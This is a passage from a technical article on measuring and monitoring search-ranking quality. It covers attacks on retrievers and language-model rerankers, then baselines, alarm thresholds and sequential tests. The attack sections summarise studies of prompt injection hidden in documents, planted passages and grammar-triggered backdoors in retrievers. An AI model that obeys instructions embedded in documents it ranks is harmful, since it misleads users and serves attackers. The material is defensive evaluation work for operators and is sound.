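| Text aimed at a reranker | Instructions inside a document | A language model prefers that document | Share of comparisons that the document newly wins |
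| Hidden trigger | The model's training data or parameters | The model fails only on certain queries | Results with the trigger compared with results without it |

Researchers call several of these measures the "attack success rate", so two published rates may not be comparable.

Different measures can favour different attacks, even when they track only the edited documents. Suppose one document rises from rank 80 to rank 60 and another from rank 4 to rank 1. Both attacks succeed if any rise counts. The first document gains 20 ranks and the second only 3, but the normalised ranking shift, which divides the ranks gained by the original rank, is 25% for the first and 75% for the second. Few users would see the first document even at rank 60, so a report should include the final position as well as the gain.

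Liu and colleagues also list ways to measure how noticeable an attack is, such as spam detectors, grammar checkers and human reviewers. They consider keyword stuffing a minor threat because it is easy to detect, even though it can still fool neural rankers.

### Planted documents

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* also tested planted documents on the eight retrievers it tested with altered queries. The researchers added 10 or 50 documents to collections of millions. They had full access to each retriever's parameters and fitted the documents to training queries, then measured success on other queries. An attack succeeded on a query if at least one planted document appeared in the top 20. The table shows the average success rate over five runs with 50 planted documents.

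| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ten planted documents were enough to reach the top 20 on 49% to 94% of Contriever's queries. The researchers link this weakness to Contriever's scoring, in which a document's score grows with the length of its vector. A planted document with a very long vector can therefore score highly on many unrelated queries.

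The difference in vulnerability was hard to predict from ordinary ranking quality. On MS MARCO, Contriever scores almost as well as Qwen3 on unaltered queries, but the attack succeeded on 89.3% of queries against Contriever and 0.3% against Qwen3.

The top-20 measure has the opposite weakness to MRR, because it can count harmless attacks. A planted document at rank 20 counts as much as one at rank 1, even if the system passes only the top five passages to a language model. The planted documents were also strings of word fragments in several languages, which a reader would spot at once and a filter might remove, but the test included no such defences.

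Documents made to attack one retriever hardly ever worked on another. The success rate stayed below 1% for every pairing of the eight models on all three datasets, even against Contriever. Keeping the choice of model secret therefore seems to help against an attacker who has no other access, but not much if the attacker can guess which public model the operator downloaded.

Attackers who can query a system can also collect its ranked lists, train an imitation of its model on them and fit their documents to the imitation, as Liu and colleagues describe. Each list contains a lot of information about the model, so the attacker often has plenty of training data. The study's researchers call this an important open threat, but they did not test it because faithful imitations of large retrievers are expensive to train, and a poor imitation would make the retriever look safer than it is. The result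 below 1% therefore covers only attackers who reuse documents made for some other model.

### Text aimed at a language-model reranker

A language model that reranks documents may follow instructions inside them. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two kinds of inserted text. One tells the model to choose the document that contains it, and the other changes what the model should count as relevant.

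The researchers first measured how often the inserted text made a reranker prefer a document it had previously passed over. They then measured nDCG@10 on the 2019 Deep Learning queries after inserting the text into every irrelevant document in BM25's top 100. The table shows each reranker's lowest score across the two kinds of text and two positions in the document.

| Reranker | nDCG@10, clean | nDCG@10, worst attack | Drop rate |
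|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.729 | 0.074 | 90% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.720 | 0.090 | 88% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.746 | 0.140 | 81% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.233 | 0.229 | 2% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 0.695 | 0.691 | 1% |

Any metric would show the losses in the first three rows. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025), the study that Yin and colleagues set out to reproduce, found similar losses. For example, Llama 3 70B's nDCG fell from 74.3 to 7.4 out of 100. But both studies put the text in every irrelevant candidate before measuring nDCG. A single seller or website would usually control only a few candidates, and the loss could then be as small as the one calculated earlier.

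The two low drop rates have different explanations. Gemma 3 1B already ranked worse than BM25, which scored 0.506, so it had little ranking quality to lose. Flan-T5 XL ranked well and kept its score. Yin and colleagues suggest that its architecture protects it, since part of the model processes text in both directions, although its training also differs from that of the other models. When they asked Flan-T5 to rank a whole list at once, the attack success rate was 0%, but only because the model never produced a valid list. Evaluators should check that a model produces valid rankings before they treat a 0% attack success rate as evidence of robustness.

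Attacks with similar success rates can reduce ranking quality by very different amounts. For Qwen3 32B, instructions to choose the document succeeded in 90% of comparisons when placed at the end of the document and 86% when placed at the beginning, but nDCG@10 fell by 78% with the instructions at the end and 44% with them at the beginning. The measures can diverge partly because an attack also counts as successful when one irrelevant document replaces another, which does not affect nDCG.

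The reranker may also help an attack that began in the first retrieval step. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) followed seven attacks through a complete retrieval-augmented system. Adding a reranker moved the attacked documents up on average for all seven attacks, and four of the attacks reached an average rank of about 3.25. If the right answer is at rank 1, an attacked document at rank 3 does not change MRR. Passing only the top five documents to the language model partly offset the reranker's effect by excluding some attacked documents at ranks 6 to 10. An operator who measures only one step could therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger.

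### Rewritten product descriptions

Sellers can also try to raise a product's rank without giving the reranker any instructions. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 13,746 shopping requests, each matched with ten Amazon listings. The rerankers were five language models from 2025: Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers rewrote one listing and measured how many places it gained.

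Overt manipulation usually backfired when the rerankers were given a simple warning to rank manipulative descriptions lower and list any products that looked questionable. The tests covered 14 manipulative styles, including fake reviews and invented awards, on 200 pairs of requests and products. Products tended to lose more places when they used styles that the rerankers flagged more often. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks, while some attacks worked better on the other three models.

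Bagga and colleagues then used an automatic optimiser to revise four rewriting prompts, three of them manipulative, so that the product would rise in the ranking without being flagged. Averaged over the 20 combinations of prompt and reranker, the flag rate fell by 60 percentage points and the product ranked 2.2 places higher than with the original prompts. With GPT-5 as the reranker, descriptions that were originally full of superlatives went from losing 4.14 places to gaining 0.52. The revised prompts asked for neutral, factual prose, and the researchers conclude that the gains came from better content.

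The flag rate can't establish this conclusion, though it is plausible. The same model both ranks and flags the products, so a false claim that it fails to detect could raise a product's rank and also go unflagged. Three volunteers compared 100 rewritten descriptions with the originals and gave them an average faithfulness score of 91 out of 100, but those descriptions came from an ordinary prompt, not from the prompts that began as manipulation.

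MRR would be almost useless for monitoring this kind of shop. In one check of the dataset, about nine of the ten listings were relevant to the request. If exactly nine are relevant, a random order puts a relevant product first 90% of the time and second otherwise, which gives an MRR of 0.95. A seller could also take first place from a better product without changing the score.

The E-GEO results look much better than those of Yin and colleagues. Only the E-GEO prompt is known to have included a warning, but the two studies also used different models and tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference the warning explains.

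### Hidden triggers

Attacks built into the model itself are the hardest to see in average scores. An attacker can train a model to behave normally on most inputs but fail when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which studies language models in general, points out that an evaluator would have to guess the phrase to find it by testing.

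Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, built such a retriever with grammatical errors as the trigger. They tampered with part of its training data and planted 10,000 passages in a collection of 21 million. The table shows how often the top five results included the right passage and how often they included a planted one.

| Dataset | Right passage, clean model | Right passage, altered model, ordinary queries | Right passage, altered model, triggered queries | Planted passage, ordinary queries | Planted passage, triggered queries |
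|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68.5% | 67.4% | 47.9% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| TriviaQA | 70.5% | 71.1% | 57.6% | 0.8% | 41.9% |
| SQuAD | 33.5% | 34.1% | 23.0% | 1.5% | 52.2% |

On ordinary queries, the altered model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one, and slightly better on two of the datasets, so an alarm on the average score would not have gone off. On queries with grammatical errors, accuracy fell by 11 to 20 points. Testing with such queries would expose the drop, but an operator might mistake it for the usual fragility to badly written queries. The planted passages in the results are much stronger evidence of an attack.

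Long and her colleagues also define a useful metric, safe retrieval accuracy, which counts a query as a success only if the right passage is in the top k and no planted passage is. On TriviaQA with k = 50, the altered model found the right passage somewhat less often for triggered queries (77.4%) than for ordinary ones (83.6%), but safe retrieval accuracy fell from 80.0% to 22.3% because most triggered queries also retrieved a planted passage.

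More recent retrievers can have the same problem, even when nobody has tampered with the documents. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, studied an attacker who supplies an altered retriever to a system in which a language model searches repeatedly before it answers. They measured answer quality rather than MRR, using F1, which scores how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The altered retrievers changed F1 by at most 1.92 points out of 100 on ordinary questions, sometimes raising it, but with the trigger F1 fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points.

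If a trigger occurred in 2% of queries and lowered the score by 30 points each time, the overall score would fall by 0.6 points, well within the differences Xu and colleagues found on ordinary questions. Breaking the scores down by the words in each query might reveal a trigger that is a common word, but a rare phrase may never occur in the test set. The origin of the model and its training data is therefore worth checking separately, whatever the ranking scores are.

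### What to measure besides MRR

An attack test needs measures that follow the attacker's document as well as the right answer:

- Attack success rate at a depth that matters, such as the top five if a language model receives five passages.
- The rank of the target document before and after the attack, at each step of the system.
- Safe retrieval accuracy.
- Results on sensitive queries, such as those about medicines, payments or security settings, reported one by one.

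A separate set of sensitive queries partly solves the sampling problem, because the operator can include the queries an attacker is most likely to choose. The set must still be fairly large to reveal a rare failure. If an attack succeeds on 1% of such queries, the operator must test about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

The attack success rate can also mislead when an operator uses it to judge a defence. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the same questions under four conditions, with and without planted passages and with and without a defence. In one test on 100 HotpotQA questions, the attacker's false answer appeared in 60 responses without a defence. The TrustRAG defence removed it from 20 responses but introduced it into 20 others, so the total was still 60. Counting only the prevented cases would have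 made the defence appear to stop a third of the attacks.

The matching rule made the defence look worse than it was. It counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained the attacker's text, even if the answer rejected the claim. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed answers, they confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 new failures. The other 14 answers mentioned the false claim but questioned or rejected it. An operator should read a sample of the attacks counted as successful before acting on the success rate.

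Another check is to rerun the query without the planted document. If the false answer disappears, the document probably caused it. If the answer stays, something else may be causing it, and removing the document won't repair the system.

### Why passing known attacks does not show safety

A model's true exposure is the success rate of the best attack that anyone can find. A test measures the success rate of the best attack tried so far, so it can only underestimate the exposure, and a model that withstands a hundred attacks may still be vulnerable to another.

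The poisoning attack had a 0% success rate against GTE on nearly 7,000 MS MARCO queries. That is a precise result for this attack, but testing more queries would not show how GTE responds to a different attack. The researchers can't explain why GTE resisted so well, partly because its developers have not published the details of its training, so there is little reason to expect the same resistance to new attacks.

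Some reassuring results have not held up against adaptive attackers, who adjust their method to the system they target. In a small case study on 156,000 documents from a network security company, *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that attacks not fitted to the collection never succeeded, while fitted ones always reached rank 1 or 2. It also found that combining word matching with dense retrieval made attacks much harder, though attackers who took both methods into account still succeeded 20% to 44% of the time. *ProGRank* (2026), which proposes its own defence, notes that adaptive attacks weaken many existing defences.

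An attacker can sometimes evade detection by planting more passages. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that flags unusual retrieval scores. With one planted passage among the five retrieved, it caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's text. With five planted passages, it caught none, probably because no passage stood out from the rest.

Reusing a stored collection of old attacks can also make a new retriever look safer than it is, because documents fitted to one retriever rarely work on another. If an operator replaces Contriever and reruns the old attack documents, the success rate could fall from above 90% to below 1% even if the new model is just as easy to attack. To compare the two models fairly, the evaluator must fit new attacks to the replacement, with the same effort and the same number of documents.

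## How should baselines and alarm thresholds be set?

Operators measure a drop in ranking quality against a baseline, the score they treat as normal. The alarm threshold is the size of drop that calls for action. The baseline and threshold together determine how often false alarms occur and how long a real decline can go unnoticed.

### Three baselines

| Baseline | What it detects well | What it misses |
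|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference set | Changes in the model, the index or the software | New subjects, and answers that have become wrong since labelling |
| Rolling sample of live queries | Losses that users experience now, including on new subjects | Slow decline, if the comparison is with recent weeks |
| Pivot system | Losses that the monitored model suffers and the pivot doesn't | Weaknesses that both systems share |

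Google Cloud's *Evaluate search quality* recommends using the same query set for every evaluation. This makes comparisons most precise but misses problems with queries outside the set. If the operator also freezes the documents, an unchanged model should reproduce its old score, and any difference suggests a cause in the software. If the operator fixes only the queries and labels and runs the search on the live index, the score also reflects new, missing or damaged documents.

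A rolling sample reflects current searches, but it needs fresh labels, and its score changes with the mix of queries. A pivot, used with the measures that Keller and colleagues tested, helps show whether a drop comes from harder data or a worse model. The baselines are most informative together. If the live score falls while the score on the frozen set stays steady, the operator should check new queries and subjects first. If both fall, a fault in the index or the model is more likely.

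### When to renew the baseline

Labels go out of date, so even a frozen set eventually needs replacing. GOV.UK, the British government's website, replaces its sets every month. The developer page *search-api-v2-beta-features* describes lists of queries and target pages, most of them built from users' clicks, that stay fixed for a calendar month. Scores often jump when new lists come in, so the team runs this month's and last month's lists side by side. If the November list scores 0.88 on both 30 November and 1 December, while the December list scores 0.84, the difference comes from the new list and not from a change in the search results.

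The overlap explains the jump between months, but it doesn't protect against slow decline. If a useful page gradually falls in the ranking, fewer people click on it, and the next list built from clicks is less likely to include it. In the worst case, the score could start every month at 0.90 and end it at 0.89. According to *GOV.UK Site search alerts and monitoring*, the team receives a warning when nDCG@10 on the click-based list drops below 85%. In this example, that warning would never go off, although the monthly losses would add up to 0.12 in a year.

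Adding up the changes within each month would expose the loss, because every change compares scores on the same list. But the total has a larger error than any single change. If each monthly change has an independent standard error of 0.008, the sum of twelve has a standard error of √12 × 0.008, or about 0.028. Ageing labels also push every monthly change slightly downwards, so if the total falls, the team should relabel some of the old queries before concluding that the model has got worse.

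A baseline that moves every day can miss slow declines. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation, runs every four hours and compares each run's mean score with the average of the past seven days. A drop of 1.5 points triggers a warning, and a drop of 2.5 points triggers a critical alert. To catch slow declines, it also compares the seven-day average with a 30-day average and issues a warning when the gap reaches 1.0 point.

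Suppose the score falls steadily by r points a day and every run has the same weight. The seven-day average is then about 3.5 days old and the 30-day average about 15 days old, so the gap between them stays at 11.5 × r. It reaches 1.0 only if r is at least 0.087 points a day, or 2.6 points a month. Without noise, a steady decline of 2 points a month would never set off either check. A third comparison, with a score fixed at launch, would detect such a decline.

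It is safest to renew the baseline on dates chosen in advance, to keep an overlap between the old and new sets, and to wait until any alarm has been explained. If an operator renews the baseline because the score has fallen, the lower score becomes the new baseline.

### Why a fixed 5% rule fails

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the score falls 5% below the baseline. With a baseline MRR of 0.60, that is a drop of 0.03. If the operator scores 200 fresh queries each week and the standard deviation of the reciprocal rank is 0.4, the standard error is 0.4 ÷ √200 = 0.028. The threshold is then 1.06 standard errors below the baseline, so chance alone triggers the alarm in about 14% of weeks, or about seven times a year.

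That calculation assumes the operator knows the baseline exactly. If the 0.60 was estimated from another 200 queries, the standard error of the difference would be 0.04 and the chance of a false alarm in a given week would be about 23%.

The table shows how the same rule behaves with other sample sizes, again with an exact baseline.

| Queries per week | Alarm with no change | Alarm with a real drop of 0.02 | Alarm with a real drop of 0.05 |
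|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 43% | 64% |
| 200 | 14% | 36% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 21% | 94% |
| 7,000 | almost never | 2% | almost always |

With 50 queries, an alarm is weak evidence about the model because it goes off almost a third of the time anyway. With 7,000 queries, a real drop of 0.02 is more than four standard errors and quite certain, but the alarm doesn't go off in 98% of weeks. That is a mistake only if a drop of 0.02 is harmful. The rule uses one number to set both how large a drop matters and how strong the evidence must be, which are separate questions.

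The same percentage threshold is also a smaller absolute drop for a weaker model. For a system with an MRR of 0.30 and the same standard deviation, 5% is only 0.015, and with 200 queries the false alarm rate doubles to about 30%.

### Scoring the same queries twice

Much of the noise comes from differences between queries, and it partly cancels out when the operator scores the same queries under both conditions. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reciprocal rank in each condition and ρ the correlation between a query's two scores. The variance of the difference for one query is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², which simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ). For n queries:

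- Standard error with two separate samples = σ × √(2 ÷ n)
- Standard error with the same queries = σ × √(2(1 − ρ) ÷ n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a difference when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of detection (80% power), the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The smallest drop the test can reliably detect is therefore 2.80 standard errors.

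With 1,000 queries per sample and σ = 0.4, comparing separate samples gives a standard error of 0.0179 and a detectable drop of 0.050. Using the same queries both times, with a correlation of 0.8 between each query's two scores, lowers the standard error to 0.0080 and the detectable drop to 0.022. Separate samples would need 5,000 queries each to match this, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5.

The correlation should be measured rather than assumed. It may be well above 0.8 when two versions differ only in a small update, but it could be far lower when the whole retriever is replaced. At a correlation of 0.5, the detectable drop is 0.035. The simplest method is to compute the difference between the two versions for each query and take the standard deviation of those differences, which already accounts for the correlation.

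Pinterest uses this design in live experiments. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes sampling queries that appear in both the control group and the group with the new ranking. A language model labels the top 25 results for each query, and analysts compare the two groups query by query.

Fresh queries from successive weeks can't be paired in this way, but stratified sampling removes some of their noise. The operator divides queries into types, or strata, and samples a fixed share from each, so the mix no longer varies by chance. In the earlier example, 80% of queries were factual, with an average of 0.70, and 20% were technical, with an average of 0.40. The difference between the types contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.0144 to the total variance of 0.16, so removing it reduces the standard error by only about 5%.

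The gain from stratifying is larger when query types differ more. *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (2026), also from Pinterest, found large differences in average score between its strata. Stratifying had been impractical with human assessors because each stratum needs many labelled queries. Labels from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, made it affordable.

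### Choosing a tolerance from the harm

The tolerance is the largest drop the operator is willing to ignore, and it should be based on the harm a drop would do rather than on past variation in the score. For example, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, a public record of how GOV.UK's site search works, reports 3–4 million searches a month and notes that most users click one of the top three results. It says poor results can waste users' time or mislead them about what they need to do.

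At 3.5 million searches a month, a drop of 0.02 in MRR could mean that the right page slipped from rank 1 to rank 2 in 4% of searches, or 140,000 a month. If each slip delays a user by five seconds, the total delay is about 190 hours. The same drop could also mean that the right page disappeared from the results in 2% of searches, or 70,000 a month. If each disappearance delays a user by two minutes, the total is more than 2,300 hours, not counting anyone who acted on the wrong page.

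For a company's internal search with 5,000 searches a month, the milder version of the same drop would waste about 17 minutes, less time than an investigation would take. The two operators therefore need different tolerances even if their models and scores are identical. Both would benefit from a separate limit on the share of searches with no relevant result in the top three.

A tolerance is useful only if the test can detect a drop of that size. For a paired comparison with 80% power at the 5% level:

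- Queries needed = 2.80² × 2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ (smallest drop to detect)²

For a drop of 0.01, with σ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.8, this gives about 5,000 queries. An operator who has only 1,000 will often miss drops under about 0.022, and lowering the alarm threshold would only add false alarms.

### Before a release and after it

An operator uses a release check to decide whether a new version should replace the old one. The operator can run both versions on the same queries and documents, and usually decides once. In continuous monitoring, the operator tests repeatedly whether the version in service has got worse, for as long as the service runs.

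The burden of proof also differs between monitoring and release checks. Suppose the tolerance is 0.02 and a paired test on 1,000 queries finds a drop of 0.015, with a standard error of 0.008. The one-sided 95% limits for the true drop are 0.002 and 0.028. A monitor should not raise an alarm, because the true drop could be well within tolerance. A cautious release check should still block the new version, because the true drop could also exceed the tolerance. Keeping the old version does little harm, so release should require evidence that the drop is within tolerance.

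A test on stored queries can miss problems that appear only in live traffic. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a 48-hour "shadow" phase that compares a proposed ranking model with older baselines on live traffic before release. A model that does badly on weekend queries could still pass if the phase ran only on weekdays.

The next step may be a canary test, in which the operator randomly assigns users to the current software or the release candidate and blocks the candidate if it performs significantly worse (*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, 2020). Any fault affects real users, so the operator wants to stop as early as possible and must check the results repeatedly. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix automated the decision to stop with a test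 that, unlike ordinary significance tests, stays valid under continuous checking.

### What repeated testing does to false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one week out of 20 when nothing has changed. Over 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one is:

- 1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93, or 93%

A weekly test at the 5% level produces an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. To reduce the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, each weekly test must run at about the 0.1% level. With 1,000 queries a week and an exact baseline, that raises the alarm limit from a drop of 0.021 to one of 0.039, and many real losses would be too small to trigger an alarm.

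Pooling all the data since launch and testing again each week doesn't solve the problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated up to 1,000 observations with a constant mean and recomputed a standard 90% lower bound as they arrived. At any single sample size chosen in advance, the bound was wrong in about 10% of simulations, as intended. But the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

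They also tried dividing the permitted error among the tests. Halving the share each week leaves only about a thousandth of the total for week 10. Reducing the share more slowly works better but still wastes information, because the tests reuse much of the same accumulated data and the correction treats each one as a separate chance of error.

### A cumulative-sum chart step by step

A weekly test also throws away the evidence from earlier weeks. Five slightly poor weeks in a row are more suspicious than one, and a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up. Manufacturers have long used these charts to detect small shifts in a production process. For a falling MRR:

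- New sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + baseline − this week's MRR − allowance)

The allowance is a small amount subtracted every week so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. The alarm goes off when the sum passes a limit. In this invented example, the baseline is 0.60, the allowance 0.006 and the limit 0.063. The true MRR falls by 0.02 after week 3.

| Week | MRR | Drop from 0.60 | Drop minus allowance | Sum |
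|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.611 | −0.011 | −0.017 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.588 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.604 | −0.004 | −0.010 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.573 | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.589 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.590 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.576 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.070 |

The alarm goes off in week 8, the fifth week after the change. A steady drop of 0.02 adds an average of 0.02 − 0.006 = 0.014 a week, so the sum reaches the limit in about 0.063 ÷ 0.014 = 4.5 weeks. The 5% rule would not have triggered an alarm, because no weekly value fell below 0.57.

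The chart also gives a rough date and size for the change. The sum was last zero in week 3, so the decline probably began after that. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, estimates the size of the shift by dividing the final sum by the number of weeks since it was zero, then adding the allowance. Here that gives 0.070 ÷ 5 + 0.006 = 0.020.

These settings suit 1,000 fresh queries a week, which give a standard error of 0.0126. The allowance is roughly half a standard error, and the limit is about five standard errors. A table in *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for the SAS statistics software, gives an average of 931 weekly checks between false alarms at those values, or nearly 18 years. Rounding the allowance down to 0.006 shortens this to roughly 14 years.

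A limit of three standard errors on each week's score would give about the same rate of false alarms, one in 14 years, but would take 13 weeks on average to catch a drop of 0.02. The single-week limit is as fast or faster for sudden, large losses, so the textbook chapter mentions running both together. Operators of web services use a similar combination for failed requests. GOV.UK's alerts go off when the success rate stays below 99% over five minutes, 99.9% over an hour or 99.99% over a day, so a smaller shortfall has to last longer to set off an alert.

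A larger allowance suits an operator who cares only about larger drops. With an allowance of 0.75 standard errors and a limit of 3.75, the SAS table gives 1,376 weeks between false alarms, and a drop of 1.5 standard errors still takes just under six weeks to catch. But a drop of half a standard error takes 66 weeks to catch instead of 38.

The chart is sensitive to errors in the baseline because it adds them up every week. If the operator estimated the baseline from a single week of 1,000 queries, it could easily be too high by one standard error. Every normal week would then count as a small drop, and the chart would raise a false alarm after about ten weeks. Even a baseline averaged over 16 weeks is typically off by a quarter of that amount. If it is too high by that much, the time between false alarms falls from 931 weeks to 142.

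After a repair, the operator can restart the sum at half the limit rather than zero. If the repair didn't work, this shortens the average delay before an alarm from 10.4 periods to 6.4 for a shift of one standard error. False alarms become only slightly more frequent.

### The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas

The figures in the SAS table assume independent, normally distributed scores with a known average. Podkopaev and Ramdas drop most of these assumptions and build the tolerance into the test. Their test is meant to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts, those that worsen performance by more than the tolerance.

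They measure performance by a loss, which is higher when the model does worse. Its average over the population is the risk. For a ranking model, the loss can be 1 − reciprocal rank, so an MRR of 0.60 becomes a risk of 0.40. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the average loss on labelled reference queries and add a margin of error, which gives an upper bound on the true reference risk.
2. Add the tolerance.
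3. After each newly labelled live query, or each batch, compute a lower bound on the live risk.
4. Sound the alarm if the lower bound exceeds the result of step 2.

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. If the reference bound and the whole live sequence each have a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the operator checks.

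The method requires a bounded loss, and reciprocal rank fits because it lies between 0 and 1. nDCG is also bounded, but the rank itself isn't, because an answer could be at position 10 or 10 million. Without a bound, a few extreme values that haven't appeared yet could completely change the average. The method also requires independent observations, and near-copies in a query log aren't independent. Labels may arrive late, but the labeled queries must be representative of live traffic. If assessors label easy queries first, the test measures the risk only on easy queries.

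An operator can also set a relative tolerance, but it applies to the risk rather than to the MRR. A 5% increase in a risk of 0.40 is 0.02, while a 5% fall in an MRR of 0.60 is 0.03.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones. With 1,000 reference queries, the margin in the reference bound is about 0.025 under the earlier assumptions, close to the value Podkopaev and Ramdas report for their simulations. With a measured risk of 0.40 and a tolerance of 0.02, the lower bound on the live risk must therefore exceed 0.445 to set off the alarm. A real drop in MRR of less than about 0.045 would rarely do so, no matter how many live queries the operator labels. A larger reference set would shrink the margin and make smaller drops detectable.

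When performance drifts, the test measures the running risk, which is the average over all queries since monitoring began, so a long good period can hide a later decline. Suppose a model has a risk of 0.40 for 50 weeks and 0.50 afterwards. The running risk passes 0.445 only after another 41 weeks, although MRR has fallen by 0.10. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) still uses the running risk, so it is subject to this delay, as the older method is.

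Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way around this problem by starting a new test at every time point and sounding the alarm when any test rejects. The guarantee is weaker because false alarms will eventually happen, but the average time until one is at least 1 ÷ δ periods, where δ is the error rate of each test. With weekly batches and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed average is only 20 weeks. To guarantee an average of at least five years, δ must be about 0.004.

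*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the risk ever exceeds a fixed level by betting that it does. The stake starts at 1, and each query multiplies it by 1 + λ × (loss − level), where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from past data only. With a level of 0.42 and λ = 0.5, a query with no relevant result (loss 1) multiplies the stake by 1.29, and a query with a perfect result (loss 0) multiplies it by 0.79.

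If the risk never exceeds 0.42, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so reaching 20 justifies an alarm at the 5% level. If the risk were 0.50 from the start, the stake would typically reach 20 after around 150 queries. But with a fixed bet, a long good period shrinks the stake to almost nothing, and recovering then takes many bad queries. *E-detectors* (2022) combines this kind of evidence with the CUSUM idea, and its method guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms for bounded data.

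These guarantees have barely been tested on ranking data. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested theirs on simulated data and altered images. In one test on handwritten digits, only moving the digits within the image consistently triggered the alarm, although it looked like the mildest change to a person. This supports measuring the model's loss instead of judging a change by how large it looks.

### Many groups and probes at once

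An overall score can hide a loss on one type of query, so operators also track scores for separate groups of queries and for several probes. Each added monitor is another chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent monitors each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given week, the chance of at least one that week is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Timans and colleagues point out that the guarantee of their sequential test holds across time for each monitor separately. The chance of a false alarm can therefore grow with the number of monitors. The simple correction is to divide the permitted error by that number. Twenty tests at 0.25% each have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if their results are correlated.

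The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position × 5% ÷ m, and flags that p-value and all smaller ones. Suppose five query groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.20 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three groups. Dividing 5% by five gives every group a limit of 0.01, which would flag only the first.

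*Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025) compared corrections for multiple comparisons in simulations and on real retrieval results. The Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences between paired scores, had the highest power with or without the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A randomised version of Tukey's HSD kept false positives almost exactly at the intended rate but had very low power. Every method had almost no power when there were few queries. These were one-off comparisons between systems, so an operator who applies the procedure every week still has to account for repeated testing.

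Groups that are too small need either several months of pooled data or a fixed set of queries large enough for a paired comparison, because no correction can make up for too little data. It also makes sense to reserve most of the permitted error for the overall score and the few groups where failure would do the most harm.

### Noise between reruns

A frozen reference set removes sampling noise between dates, but the score may still vary from run to run. Approximate vector search can return slightly different candidates after the index is rebuilt, and a language model used as a reranker or assessor may give different outputs for the same input.

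The operator can measure the noise between runs by running the same model on the same set ten times with nothing changed. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.004, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.004 = 0.0057. A drop of 0.01 is less than two of these standard deviations, so it is weak evidence that anything has changed. Averaging four runs at each date halves the standard deviation of the difference.

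Submitting the current model as if it were a new release is a useful test of the whole alarm. A check at the 5% level should reject the model in about 5% of repeated trials. If it rejects the model in 20% of them, the standard error is too small, perhaps because the queries aren't independent or because the calculation left out rerun noise.

### What to do when an alarm goes off

The response to an alarm should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do. An investigation takes little effort, so a weak signal can justify one. Rolling back to an older model also removes the newer model's improvements, and it helps only if the newer model caused the drop in ranking quality.

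| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
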